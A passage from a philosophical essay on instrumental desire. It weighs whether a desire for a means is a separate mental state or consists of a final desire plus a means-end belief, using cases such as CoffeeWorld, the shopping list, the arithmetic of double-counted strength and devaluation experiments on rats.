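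It is hard to be sure that anyone ever wants an end without wanting what they know to be the means. A man who knows that exercise would help his heart but never gets off the sofa may want to exercise, but want to rest more. Or he may no longer care much about his health. Finlay's account of wanting implies that some such description must be right. The argument from necessitation concerns whether a person wants the means at all, and a very weak desire may have no noticeable effect.

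### What rationality requires

The simplest form of the rule is that if you want an end and believe that something is a means to it, rationality requires you to want the means. Philosophers usually read rules like this as forbidding a combination of attitudes. Jane would break the rule if she wanted health and believed that exercise promotes it but didn't want to exercise. She could comply either by wanting to exercise or by ceasing to want health. Similarly, a man who wants revenge doesn't have to start wanting an effective way to get it, because he can give up wanting revenge.

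A requirement seems pointless if nobody can break it. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates this with a king from a story by Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, who commands people to do only what they would have done anyway. Some philosophers think that theories on which our reasons come from our desires yield equally empty instructions. The simplest reductive view would also make the requirement to want the means empty. If wanting the means were just wanting the end and believing that the means would help achieve it, nobody could have that desire and belief without wanting the means.

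Some philosophers might welcome this result. Nagel, Korsgaard and Jean Hampton have used the requirement against the theory that everything we ought to do depends on what we want. They argue that we ought to take the means to our ends whatever those ends are, so at least one "ought" doesn't depend on any particular desire, and there may be others. Finlay (*Against all reason?*, 2009) answers them by questioning whether the requirement exists. It would have to be something people could reasonably be expected to meet but could also violate, and he argues that no interpretation of it is both.

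Smith keeps the requirement but treats it as a requirement that final desires and means-end beliefs cohere. In the symposium by Smith and Harcourt, he denies that it is a condition on choices or intentions, or that it has any special connection with reasoning. The bookseller who has forgotten about the side door would fail to meet it because his desire and belief are not combined, whether or not he is missing a further state. Smith adds that this coherence can be local or more global. The version of John who wants to take the pills but has no desire just to exercise might be coherent only locally.

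The requirement also needs some limits. A woman who would like her kitchen to be slightly warmer may know that setting fire to the curtains would warm it, but it would be strange to call her irrational for never having wanted to do so. One solution is to apply the requirement only when a person is attending to the fact that the means would serve something she wants. While the woman isn't attending to this fact, she neither meets nor violates the requirement, because it doesn't apply to her. If she does attend to it, she has to want to set fire to the curtains, though perhaps so slightly that it would be misleading to mention it.

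Smith would not have accepted even that. In a footnote to his 1988 paper, he observed that he wanted money and believed he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance. He thought he was plainly not irrational to lack any desire to kill her, because his other desires kept him from even considering some courses of action. If he was right, the first premise of the argument from necessitation is not true in general, since a fully rational person could have the desire and the belief without wanting the means. Someone who disagrees can say that Smith did have such a desire, but that it was negligible compared with his reasons for not acting on it.

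Another limit on the requirement concerns means to something wanted only as a means. Suppose a man wants to sleep only because he wants to feel well, and he knows that a certain pill would put him to sleep but make him feel worse the next day than staying awake would. He shouldn't be required to want the pill, and he isn't if the requirement arises only from final desires, since the pill wouldn't help him feel well. The reductive view leads naturally to this restriction. If his desire to sleep is just his desire to feel well combined with a belief about sleep, it can't support a desire for the pill on its own. On the separate-state view, his desire to sleep might combine with his belief about the pill and produce a desire to take it. Defenders of that view need to add the restriction, but they can easily explain why people sometimes make the mistake of wanting such a pill.

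The condition about attention is a problem for some versions of the reductive view. If the requirement applies only to people attending to the means, the bookseller doesn't break it while he is thinking about fire exits. Only someone like the person Korsgaard described could break it. But if attention alone puts the desire and the belief in the suitable relation, as Sinhababu's account suggests, anyone subject to the requirement already satisfies it. No one can break it, so it is as empty as the king's commands.

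Defenders of the reductive view can doubt, as Finlay does, that rational agents must want the means to their ends, or they can reject the condition about attention, which is not part of Smith's account of coherence. They can also say that a suitable relation takes more than attention, as Smith's appeal to a rational capacity implies, but then they have to explain what more it takes without just saying that the person comes to want the means. The separate-state view more easily allows violations of the requirement, because a person could notice that something is a means to her end and fail to form the further desire. This counts in the view's favor only if people who are attending to the means do sometimes have no desire at all for them.

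## Whether a desire for a means can outlive its grounds

When Rosa learns that the pub has stopped serving beer, she normally stops wanting to go there, without having to talk herself out of it. Michael Smith thinks that desires for means generally end like this, and he takes it as evidence for the reductive view. If her desire for beer and her belief about the pub merely caused her desire to go, we might expect the desire to go to persist after she lost the belief, since effects can outlast their causes.

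### The argument from disappearance

Smith calls it "a striking fact" that an instrumental desire disappears as soon as a person loses the final desire or the means-end belief behind it. He asks why it should do so if that desire and belief are only part of its causal history. *theorizing about desire* (2008) makes a similar point about someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. We could say that he wants to eat the apple, or only that he wants a pleasant taste and wrongly believes that the apple will provide one. The second description seems, if anything, to explain better why he stops eating as soon as he discovers the truth.

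Cox agrees with Smith's conclusion but thinks that he reaches it too quickly. Rosa's desire to go to the pub could be a separate state and still depend at every moment on her desire for beer and her belief, as a light depends on its switch. *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* therefore recasts Smith's argument as an inference to the best explanation. The reductive view explains why the instrumental desire disappears when the final desire or the belief does. To explain this, defenders of the separate-state view have to add an assumption, that the instrumental desire remains causally dependent on the other two states after it has formed. Cox also argues that causal connections sometimes fail, so if this one existed, we would expect some instrumental desires to persist after the final desire or the belief has gone, without having become final desires themselves.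 According to Cox, nobody has observed any that do.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody has observed strays, desires for a means that outlive their grounds. Cox's general statement about how desires for a means come and go covers only people who are disposed to follow the rules of rationality. Defenders of the separate-state view can accept it, because they can say that a rational person drops a desire for a means once it has lost its point. The two views disagree about everyone else. On the reductive view, coming to want a means may take some rational capacity, but ceasing to want it takes none. Similarly, a wall takes work to build, but it is gone once somebody carts the bricks away, whether or not the builder does anything. So even if Rosa is tired and muddled, she must stop wanting to go to the pub when she stops believing that it serves beer. On the separate-state view,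 tiredness could keep her from losing the desire, just as it could have kept her from forming it.

### Pruss's argument from inertia

Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, argues that the separate-state view leads to a contradiction. He starts from the premise that a person has an instrumental desire for something only if she believes it is a means to something she desires. Suppose that such a desire is a separate state, and that she loses the belief. Pruss thinks mental life has a certain inertia, so losing the belief wouldn't instantly remove the desire or turn it into a final one. For a while, then, she would have an instrumental desire for something she no longer believed to be a means to anything, which the premise rules out.

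Heath White, commenting on Pruss's argument, notes that a person can give up a particular end but still believe the means serves something she wants. This vaguer belief might be enough to sustain her desire for the means as an instrumental one. Pruss answers that we can suppose she loses this belief too. If her desire were a separate state, she should still feel some pull toward the means.

This deals with White's point, but someone who believes in strays will reject the premise, because it amounts to denying that they exist. The neutral definition requires only a rational explanation, and a belief a person used to have might still explain a desire she has now. Pruss also notes that he assumes the difference between instrumental and final desires is intrinsic to them. If it depends instead on how a desire is related to other states, losing the belief could change what we should call the desire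 without changing the desire itself, just as a man becomes a widower when his wife dies, even if he is asleep.

White also compares desires with beliefs, and knows of nobody who has defended the equivalent of Pruss's view for beliefs, that a belief inferred from two others is nothing more than those two. The comparison is useful because inferred beliefs clearly can outlast their grounds. People remember that a shop closes on Mondays long after forgetting how they found out. Smith has to say that desires for means are different, and he does, because he thinks we can observe them disappearing.

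### How good the observation is

People usually lose their grounds for wanting something while they are thinking about it. Rosa, for example, might learn about the beer from a notice on the pub door. She would then have the pub, the beer and the bad news in mind at once, so the separate-state view also implies that a reasonable person in her position would quickly lose interest. Cases where someone learns the bad news while thinking about something else would help to decide between the views, but people are least likely to notice those cases.

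A stray desire would also be hard to detect. Asking a person why she wants something makes her look for the reason and discover that it has gone, which may itself end the desire. Nor can anyone tell by introspection whether a desire vanished at once or a second later. The lack of reported strays is therefore only weak evidence that there are none, although it does count against their being common, long-lasting and easy to notice.

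Some of the disappearances can also be described as cancellations. *theorizing about desire* has the example of a prisoner who wants a hacksaw so that he can break out. If he escapes without one, he isn't frustrated that he never got it, and the post takes this as a reason to count only final desires as desires. But Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think that a desire has a condition as well as an object. As *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains their view, someone may want an ice cream later on condition that he still feels like it. If he doesn't, his desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated, but cancelled. We could likewise say that the prisoner wanted the hacksaw on condition that he needed it to escape. We would then expect him not to be frustrated even if he had a separate desire for the hacksaw. This leaves open whether anything remains in his mind after the cancellation, though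 a functionalist would hesitate to call it a desire if it no longer did anything.

### The shopping list

Critics of the reductive view have looked for ordinary cases in which a desire for a means persists without the final desire and belief it was based on. For example, a man goes to the supermarket wanting eggs, milk and honey, each for the sake of something else. In the shop he remembers that he wants milk but not what he wanted it for. The critics argue that if wanting milk were just having the final desire and the belief about milk, remembering that he wants it should involve bringing these to mind. People memorize lists so that they don't have to do this. It would make sense for the mind to store desires for means as separate items, just as it stores the conclusions of reasoning without all the steps.

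One reply is that the final desire and the belief might include a disposition to think only of the means when deciding what to do. The man's desire for a pudding and his belief that it needs milk would then make him think of milk, but not of the pudding, when he is in front of the fridges. The critics concede that this is possible, but object that it is a needlessly complicated way to avoid saying that he has stored a desire for milk, and that it looks invented to save the theory.

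The reply seems better than that. People can fail to bring a state to mind without losing it, and standing desires and beliefs often guide people who aren't thinking about them. A woman can drive to work because she wants to be paid without continually recalling that desire. Sinhababu's account already holds that desires direct attention to things associated with their objects, so he at least didn't add this idea just to explain the shopping list case.

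Suppose, though, that the man has completely forgotten about the pudding. He no longer believes that milk is a means to it, but he still wants milk. A defender of the reductive view can borrow White's vaguer belief and say that the man still believes milk will serve some purpose of his. His memory may then have kept a belief about milk rather than a desire for it. We could test this by telling him that he has picked up his neighbor's list by mistake. If only the vaguer belief kept him interested, he should put the milk back. He probably would, so the shopping list shows that people store conclusions about means, but not that they store them as desires.

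### CoffeeWorld

The critics' other case is meant to remove the belief altogether. A woman wants to enjoy herself and believes that a café called CoffeeWorld sells delicious coffee, so she wants to go there next week. A friend then tells her that the coffee is awful. She believes him but doesn't connect this with her plans. If someone asks her whether the coffee is good, she says no, but if they later ask whether she wants to go there next week, she says yes. If she heard both questions together, she would probably notice the problem and change her mind, but until then she can keep wanting to go.

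The case is persuasive partly because Smith already allows that a distracted person may fail to put a desire and a belief together. If starting to want something in light of new information takes mental work, it would be surprising if stopping never did.

A single clear case of this kind would refute the claim that every instrumental desire consists, wholly or partly, of its base. A wall can survive the loss of one brick, but a desire for enjoyment, without any belief that CoffeeWorld would provide it, is not a desire to go to CoffeeWorld. The case would be an equal problem for Finlay, because this woman's desire for enjoyment can't be what moves her toward a café she doesn't expect to enjoy. But it would not show that all instrumental desires are separate states. People might usually rely on the final desire and the belief, and store a desire for the means only when they plan ahead. Cox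 regards the reductive view as a contingent hypothesis about how minds work, and could claim instead that it is true of most instrumental desires. Nor would the case show that a stored desire adds any force while its base remains.

Failing to find a desire for a means that outlives its grounds would not prove the reductive view. The desire could still be a separate state that depends so reliably on the final desire and the belief about means that it always ends when either of them does.

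### An end, an intention or an old memory

A defender of the reductive view might say that the woman now wants to go to CoffeeWorld for its own sake. People do sometimes come to value what they first wanted as a means. For example, someone who takes up ballet to impress a person he loves may end up loving ballet. The critics answer that the woman would lose interest as soon as somebody reminded her that she had only wanted to go for the coffee, whereas the dancer would not give up ballet on being reminded that he had only wanted to impress someone. This seems right if she really would lose interest. If she said she would like to see the place anyway, she would either have had another reason for going all along or have just found one.

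Or perhaps she has only an intention to go. Bratman points out that intentions resist reconsideration, so an intention could easily outlive the belief behind it. The critics reply that nobody can intend to do something without having any desire to do it. They also change the example so that CoffeeWorld is in a distant country that the woman knows she will never visit. She then has no intention of going, but she might still dream of it after hearing that the café's reputation was invented.

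The first answer will not persuade David Chan, who thinks that intention plays the role other philosophers give to a desire for the means. The version with the distant café is harder for him to explain, but it is also less clear what state remains in it. The woman may have come to enjoy the daydream itself, so that thinking about CoffeeWorld pleases her whatever the coffee is like. In any case, if her intention was caused by her desire and belief and then outlasted one of them, it is a separate state directed at the means. The reductive view would then survive only as a claim about which states should be called "desires". Sinhababu cannot appeal to intention in this way, because he thinks that intentions are a kind of desire.

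Someone could also appeal again to the disposition to think of the means, and say that the woman still thinks of CoffeeWorld when she plans her week, but it is hard to see how this helps. If the disposition depends on her belief about the coffee, it should have gone when the belief went. If it has outlived the belief, and it makes her look up the opening hours and feel pleased to find the café open on Tuesday, then it has the effects that a desire to go there would have.

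Her "yes" may instead be out of date. She remembers having wanted to go, nobody has given her a reason to think about it again, and so she reports a desire she no longer has. This is plausible if the only evidence is what she says, but less so if she also sets out for the café. Cox would have to be careful in using this explanation, because *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* also defends the view that an introspective belief about one's own attitude consists partly of that attitude, and so can't outlast it. On that view, if the woman believes by introspection that she wants to go to CoffeeWorld, she does want to, so Cox would have to say that she is relying on memory instead.

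### An old belief in a separate compartment

The most promising reply for the reductive view is that the woman still believes the coffee is delicious, and that this belief still guides her planning. Her friend's remark gave her a new belief, that the coffee is awful, without removing the old one. People do sometimes have inconsistent beliefs that they never think of together. On this account, her desire to go to CoffeeWorld still has all its grounds, and her irrationality lies in her beliefs rather than her desires.

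This explains her two answers just as well as a stray desire would. It also explains why she would change her mind if she heard both questions together, since she would then consider the two beliefs together. Smith could therefore accept everything in the original description of the case except the claim that she no longer believes the coffee is good.

But if the old belief is still there, it should have other effects. When she plans her day at CoffeeWorld, she might skip her usual coffee at breakfast to leave room for a better one, or suggest that a friend who loves coffee come along. If someone asks what she is looking forward to, she might begin to say "the coffee" before she catches herself. A woman with only a stray desire would be more likely to arrange the trip and then be unable to say what it was for. These differences are subtle, and a real person might show some of both, but they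 make the reply testable to some degree. Without them, its defenders could assume a hidden belief wherever a desire for a means persists, and the lack of observed stray desires would not support their view.

CoffeeWorld is an imagined case, so it can't settle which of these things happens in people. But it shows that we can describe a stray without contradiction, which is enough to answer Pruss's argument. Cox's argument relies on what people have observed, and against it CoffeeWorld shows only that strays could exist and go unnoticed.

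### Means that become ends

Many desires outlive the reasons people first had for them. Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is the love of money. He thought that money was originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and was worth only what it would buy. Yet some people want to possess money more than they want to spend it, and their desire for it grows while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thought this happens because they have come to associate money so strongly with what it brings that they want it for itself.

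The psychologist Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, extended the idea to adult motives in general. He was arguing against theories that trace everything people want to a few basic instincts. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may now be a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea more than ever. In others, a businessman who has long been financially secure ruins his health for the sake of his plans, and a craftsman can't bring himself to do a careless job even when careful work costs him money. Allport called such motives functionally autonomous. They grew out of earlier motives, but the remaining connection is "historical, not functional", just as a full-grown tree came from a seed but no longer depends on it.

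Neither the banker nor the miser is a counterexample to the reductive view. Smith can say that the sailor's desire to go to sea originally consisted of his desire for a living and his belief about how to earn one, and that he later acquired a new, final desire for the sea. On the separate-state view, a single desire could instead have stopped depending on that desire and belief and persisted without them. This is somewhat simpler, since one desire changes gradually instead of being replaced by another. But a final desire could also grow slowly alongside an instrumental one, and the two histories would look much the same from the outside.

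Some of these desires may not be final either. Mill wrote that the lover of money "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy by its mere possession". If the miser wants money because he believes that having it will make him happy, he still wants it as a means, though he has replaced his old belief about what it can buy with a new one about how it feels to own it. Mill denied that this was only wanting a means, because he thought money had become part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, accused Mill of contradicting himself, since he admitted that people want money for itself but argued that pleasure alone is desirable because people desire nothing else. Whoever is right, a miser's desire that rests on a new belief of this kind is not a stray.

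The simplest way to tell these possibilities apart is to tell the person that the original reason has gone. Someone with a stray desire should then lose it, as the woman does when she puts her two answers together. The banker knows he doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Allport noticed that phobias and compulsions likewise often continue after psychoanalysis has uncovered their origins. It also helps to see what would please the person. The miser is glad to have the money even if he never spends it, whereas the prisoner would get no comfort from a hacksaw that left him in his cell.

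Habit is harder to separate from a stray desire, because people can act from habit without wanting what they are doing. Mill also made this point, and held that the will starts out from desire but can come under the control of habit. Allport, however, classed habits and desires together. He reported that workers who had been offered incentives to speed up kept working at the faster pace after the incentives ended. They might still have wanted to work fast, or they might simply have got used to the pace. One difference is that a desire can make a person look for new ways to get what she wants. If the woman finds that her usual bus isn't running and looks for another route to CoffeeWorld, she is not acting merely from habit. It is also difficult to separate habit from desire in experiments that test whether animals and people continue an action after its outcome has lost its appeal.

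Allport's most suggestive examples may be interrupted tasks. He cited experiments in which people returned to interrupted tasks despite considerable opposition, and he noted that even a trivial task, taken up casually, can bother a person until she finishes it. Suppose a traveler starts a crossword only to pass the time until her train comes, but still wants to finish it after the train arrives. Her desire has outlasted its original purpose. But if she knows this and still wants to finish, she seems to want to finish the crossword for its own sake, if only for a few minutes. To find a stray, we would need someone who keeps trying to finish only because she hasn't noticed that the train is there.

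## How strong a desire for a means is, and whether its force is counted twice

As long as a desire for a means still has its grounds, its strength usually depends on them. Someone desperate for a beer will be keener to get to the pub than someone who would quite like one, and both will be less keen if they hear that the pub often runs out. The reductive view explains this easily. Defenders of the separate-state view have to explain where the separate state would get its strength, and why that strength doesn't add to the force of the desire for beer.

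### Multiplying and adding

The usual way to calculate the strength of a desire for a means is to multiply the strength of the desire for the end by how much the person thinks the means would raise the chance of getting it. If the means would serve several ends, we add up the results. Sinhababu uses this rule in his 2013 account of intention, where the force behind an action is the strength of a desire times the rise in its expected probability of satisfaction. This explains why a basketball player will shoot from behind halfcourt as time runs out. The shot will probably miss, but he wants the points badly and has no chance of getting them if he doesn't shoot.

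Suppose Jane wants to be healthy with a strength of 10 and wants company with a strength of 5. She thinks a Thursday exercise class would add 0.6 to her chance of being healthy and 0.4 to her chance of having company. Her desire for health contributes 10 × 0.6 = 6 to her desire to take the class, and her desire for company contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2, for a total of 8. But Thursday is also her only free evening for the piano, which she wants to play for its own sake with a strength of 12, so she stays home and plays.

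Expected utility theory gives the same answer. On this theory, an act's worth is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Say that without the class Jane has a 0.2 chance of being healthy and a 0.1 chance of having company, worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 in total. With the class the chances are 0.8 and 0.5, worth 10.5. The difference, 8, is the strength of her desire to take the class. An evening at the piano is worth 12 plus the original 2.5, or 14.5. The calculation has no term for a desire to take the class, because the class matters only through its effects on her health and company.

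Adding works only when the ends are independent. A dish that is both tasty and healthy may be more attractive than one that is only tasty, but someone who likes both anchovies and chocolate probably won't be doubly pleased to get them on one plate. Expected utility theory can allow for this by assigning a value to the whole outcome instead of to each part. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person must follow the theory, since some think it reasonable to give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes.

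A person's desire for a means does not always have the right strength. *Instrumental Rationality* (2007) describes an exchange between Joseph Raz and Michael Smith about whether there is a special kind of rationality concerned with means. Raz thought there was not. He saw the same weakness in a teacher who believes he ought to care about his teaching but does not, and in one who cares but does not write the detailed comments he thinks good teaching requires. Smith replied that taking means involves a distinctive capacity to "multiply out" the strength of the desire for the end and the degree of belief in the means.

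If this capacity can fail, a teacher could care a great deal about his students, be sure that comments help them, and still hardly want to write any. On the separate-state view, he has a desire to write comments that is weaker than it should be. Smith thinks there is no further state that could be weak, so he has to say that the teacher's desire and belief are only loosely connected. The suitable relation between them must then come in degrees.

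### A rise compared with what

A rise in probability has to be measured from some baseline, and Matthew Bedke compares several in *Ends to Means*, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2017). He asks how much reason people have to take the means to their ends, not how much they want to, but his formula also multiplies the weight of the end by a rise in its probability.

In one of Bedke's examples, a man wants to finish a paper. His chance of finishing is 0.75 if he stays at home or goes to a coffee shop, 0.5 if he goes to the park, and 0.25 if he goes to the movies. Bedke compares every option with the worst one available, so home and the coffee shop score 0.5 each, the park 0.25 and the movies zero. He does this because comparing each option with what the man would do otherwise can give different scores to options that are equally good for his paper. Suppose the man would go to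 the coffee shop if he didn't stay at home, and to the movies if he didn't go to the coffee shop. Staying at home would then score zero and going to the coffee shop 0.5, although his chance of finishing is the same at both.

Any fixed starting point would lead to the same choice, because subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change the differences between them. But the starting point does affect the strength we assign to each desire. If the man could also go to a nightclub, where his chance of finishing would be only 0.05, the park's score would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. Bedke has mixed feelings about letting a score depend on the other options. This dependence seems even odder for desires, since hearing about the nightclub would hardly make the man keener on the park. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing a person's options than for measuring a single desire.

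### Sixteen instead of eight

Now suppose Jane's desire to take the class is a separate state with a strength of 8. Her desires for health and company, together with her beliefs, already push her toward the class with a force of 8. If the separate state added its own force, the total would be 16, and she would give up the piano. She would then be choosing the evening that gives her less of what she wants, even though her ends and beliefs had not changed.

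Jane's desire to play the piano gets no extra force here because she wants to play for its own sake. If she wanted to play only as a means to something else, the force would double too, to 24, and the piano would still win. Counting force twice would therefore bias people toward means over things they want for their own sake, and toward roundabout means over direct ones. If Jane has to catch a bus to the class, she also wants to catch the bus, and the three desires would have a total force of 24. An equally good class next door would attract her less because she wouldn't need the bus. People don't generally choose like this, so a desire for a means doesn't add its own force to that of its base.

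Cox makes a related argument about dispositions. A rational person who wants an end, and believes that something is a means to it, is already disposed to act as if she wanted the means. A separate desire for the means would add nothing to her dispositions, so Cox calls it "motivationally redundant". Cox credits Arpaly and Schroeder with a similar observation, and gives the redundancy argument less weight than the argument that desires for means disappear when their grounds do. Together with the arithmetic, the redundancy argument creates a dilemma for defenders of the separate-state view. Either the separate desire adds force and Jane makes the wrong choice, or it adds none and it is hard to see why we should believe in it.

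A similar question arises about satisfaction. The prisoner who wants a hacksaw gets no more of what he wants if he escapes with one than without one, and *theorizing about desire* calls counting both the hacksaw and the escape "double-counting". David Chan, in an example Dealy discusses, describes a man who looks forward to seeing a dog come round the corner because the woman he loves will be walking it. Chan says the man wouldn't be at all disappointed if she appeared without the dog.

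These examples are good reasons not to count the hacksaw or the dog as extra benefits, but they don't rule out separate desires for them. Similarly, economists leave the flour that bakeries buy out of a country's total output because the price of the bread already includes its value, even though the flour exists separately.

### Passing force on

Defenders of the separate-state view can reply that Jane's desire to take the class passes on the force of her desires for health and company without adding any of its own. Those desires move her to act only through her desire to take the class, so the total stays at 8. One of the answers to Nagel that Finlay lists, though not the one he accepts, has this structure, with a desire for the means "which then motivates action directly". Sinhababu likewise says that we shouldn't add up all the things a person wants as means to a single end, as if each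 had a force of its own.

The relay also provides an answer to Cox. Jane's desires and beliefs may well be enough to dispose her to take the class, but they could do this by first producing a desire to take it. In that case, the disposition has one explanation with an extra step, rather than two that are each sufficient on their own.

Critics can still ask why a separate instrumental desire is needed. If Jane's desire for health can produce a new desire without help, it could presumably produce an action without help too. That is a fair reason to prefer the simpler view when nothing else separates the two, but it doesn't show that minds must work that way.

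A state may make a difference even if it adds no force. A bicycle chain adds no force of its own, but pedaling won't move the bicycle without it. A dashboard warning light depends on the engine, but removing its bulb doesn't affect how the car runs. To find out which of these a desire for a means resembles, we would have to change that desire while keeping the final desires and the beliefs the same.

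Suppose the piano is away for repair and Jane's only alternative to the class is a film she wants to see with a strength of 5. Normally she would go to the class. Now suppose something lowers her desire to take the class from 8 to 3, while she wants health and company as much as ever and still believes the class would help with both. If she stays in and watches the film, her desire to take the class was affecting what she did. If she goes to the class anyway, that desire had no effect, and Cox's objection stands.

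If Jane stayed in, that wouldn't quite refute the reductive view. Smith could say that the change weakened the connection between her desires and her beliefs, so that less of the force got through. He would find it harder to explain a change in the other direction. Suppose the piano is back, and something raises her desire to take the class to 13 without affecting her ends or beliefs, so that she gives up the piano. A connection that only lets force through could deliver less than 8, but it is hard to see how it could deliver more. A state with its own adjustable strength could easily rise above 8.

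A desire for a means also doesn't have to pass on the force of a final desire on every occasion. When Jane is thinking about her health, her desire for it might move her directly, and a stored desire to take the class might move her only when health is not on her mind. No force would be counted twice, as long as only one of the two desires determined how strongly she was moved at any given moment. The stored desire would then be useful only when she was not thinking about her health.

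### Storing strengths or working them out

Cox also argues that the reductive view describes a more efficient mind. If desires for means consist of other desires and beliefs, a mind needs far fewer states, and fewer dependencies between them, to have a wide range of such desires. Cox quotes a similar remark by Sydney Shoemaker, who thought it would be inefficient to store people's beliefs about their own beliefs if the original beliefs already did everything the additional ones would do.

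Cox calls this perhaps the weakest consideration in favor of the reductive view, and it looks weaker still once we count computation as well as storage. With two ends and one class, Jane needs only two multiplications and an addition, but most plans have more steps. If she can do one of three things on each of five evenings, there are 243 possible weeks, and what she does on Monday may affect which of Friday's options is best. To choose Monday's activity from her ends alone, she would have to consider 81 ways of continuing from each of the three options. If she had stored a strength for each activity, she could compare three numbers instead. Some machine-learning systems store values for the same reason.

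Stored strengths have to be updated, however. Suppose a doctor convinces Jane that the class would do nothing for her health, so the strength of her desire to take it should fall from 8 to 2. If she works out the strength each time, it will fall the next time she considers the class. If she has stored it, she has to correct that number and the numbers for catching the bus and buying gym shoes. If she misses one, she will want something more than she has reason to. If she no longer has any reason to want it, she is left with a stray desire.

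Whether storing the strengths of instrumental desires takes less work than recomputing them depends on how often a person's ends and beliefs change compared with how often she has to choose. Storing takes less work if she makes the same choice every day and rarely learns anything relevant to it. But if she is in a new city and changes her plans daily because of what she discovers, stored strengths may need correcting before she has used them. A mind that faces both situations might store some strengths and recompute others. The number of states a view posits isn't a good guide to how minds work, particularly since the reductive view also requires lasting connections between desires and beliefs.

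Dealy gives an example from his own life that seems to favor storage. In the days after the 2020 American election, he badly wanted Joe Biden to have won Michigan. He daydreamed about it, and news alerts about the state caught his attention. He wanted it for the sake of a Biden presidency, which he wanted for the sake of better policies on climate change and immigration, and he wanted those for the sake of something further. When he tried to name the final desires behind all this, he could offer only vague candidates, such as human happiness and equality, and he wasn't sure that even these were final. Yet he could easily tell that he wanted Biden to win Michigan.

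Dealy uses the example to argue against eliminating desires for means, since the desire about Michigan had the usual effects of a desire and no final desire was an obvious source of them. This isn't conclusive, because a final desire can affect someone who can't identify it, and he may have done the multiplication unconsciously. But he can't have consciously worked out the strength of his hope from his final desires. And as with the shopping list, he might have stored a belief that a win in Michigan would be very good news, rather than a desire.

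### Wanting money and a miserable job

Storing the strengths of intermediate desires can also lead to mistakes when nothing has changed. Suppose a man wants happiness for its own sake with a strength of 10. He believes that having plenty of money would add 0.3 to his chance of being happy, so he wants money with a strength of 3. A firm then offers him a job that would add 0.9 to his chance of having plenty of money. If he starts from his desire for money, he will want the job with a strength of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7.

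But the work is miserable. The job would add 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to his chance of being happy through the money, but the long hours and unpleasant colleagues would take away 0.5. His chance would fall by 0.23, so he should want to avoid the job with a strength of 2.3. A more modest and pleasant job would add only 0.2 to his chance of having plenty of money, and so 0.06 to his chance of being happy, but the work would add another 0.3. Given his desire for happiness, he should want that job with a strength of 3.6. He could also turn both down and keep looking, which would leave his chances as they are.

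| How he works out the strength | Miserable job | Pleasant job | Keep looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| From his desire for money alone | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| From his desire for happiness alone | −2.3 | 3.6 | 0 |
| From both, added together | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0 |

If he considers only money, he takes the miserable job, because he ignores every effect it would have on his happiness except through his income. If he adds his desire for money to his desire for happiness, he takes the misery into account but counts the benefit of the money twice, once as part of his happiness and once as if money were a further end. He would then prefer the pleasant job if it were on offer. But if his only alternative to the miserable job were to keep looking, he would take the miserable job, with a score of 0.4 against zero, even though it would make him less likely to be happy. If his desire for happiness alone sets the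 strengths, each effect of a job on his happiness counts once.

Multiplying from one step to the next is safe when a means affects the end only through the intermediate step. Someone who wants tomatoes for a lasagne doesn't usually have to ask why she wants lasagne, because buying tomatoes has few other effects on anything she cares about. The shortcut fails for the miserable job because, when the man assigned 0.3 to money, he didn't allow for earning it in a way that would ruin his days.

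Bedke avoids the corresponding mistake about reasons by calculating the weight of every means directly from ultimate ends. He notes that a principle for passing weight from ends to means needs a clause against reapplying it to the means, since this would generate reasons that don't come from any ultimate end. He also doesn't let an end count as a means to itself, because its weight would then count once as an end and again as a means.

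Dealy thinks that derived desires can provide reasons of their own, but that a reason based on a final desire trumps one based on a derived desire when the desires are about equally strong. In his example, Walter believes that a predictor who is right about 90 percent of the time has mailed him a coupon for a meal if she predicted that he would not go bowling tonight. The meal would give him 10 units of pleasure. If he goes bowling, his friends will buy him a meal worth 9. Staying home would be a sign that the coupon was coming but would not cause it to come, and Dealy concludes that Walter should go bowling. If we count only what an action would cause, staying home scores zero and bowling scores 9, so the strength rule gives the same answer without any trumping. Dealy's principle also covers only desires of similar strength, so it would be less help to a man whose desire for money had grown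 much stronger than his desire for happiness.

People do take miserable jobs for the money. As with the sleeping pill, the separate-state view can explain this, since a stored desire for money could combine with the man's belief about the salary before he has thought about the hours. Defenders of the reductive view have to explain why his desire for happiness doesn't also put him off the job. They can say that he hasn't yet connected the long hours with being unhappy, or that, like Mill's miser, he has come to want money for itself. If he has merely failed to make the connection, pointing it out should be able to change his mind, but if he now wants money for itself, he may accept the point and still take the job.

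## Experiments on the stored value of means in animals and people

Psychologists can produce something like the CoffeeWorld case in a laboratory. They teach an animal or a person to do something for a reward, make the reward unappealing on a separate occasion, and then see whether the action continues. On the reductive view, the desire for the means should weaken as soon as the animal or person stops wanting the end.

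### The devaluation test

Psychologists call this procedure a devaluation test, and it can be run on software agents as well as on animals. In the usual version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat pellets until it wants no more or by feeding it some and injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without giving it any food. They withhold the pellets so that the rat can't discover by pressing that the lever now brings something unpleasant, and instead has to combine what it learned earlier about the lever with what it has since learned about the pellets.

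According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), an animal passes the test only if it knows that the action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its current needs. Meeting both conditions is close to having a means-end belief and a desire for the end, whether or not a rat has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

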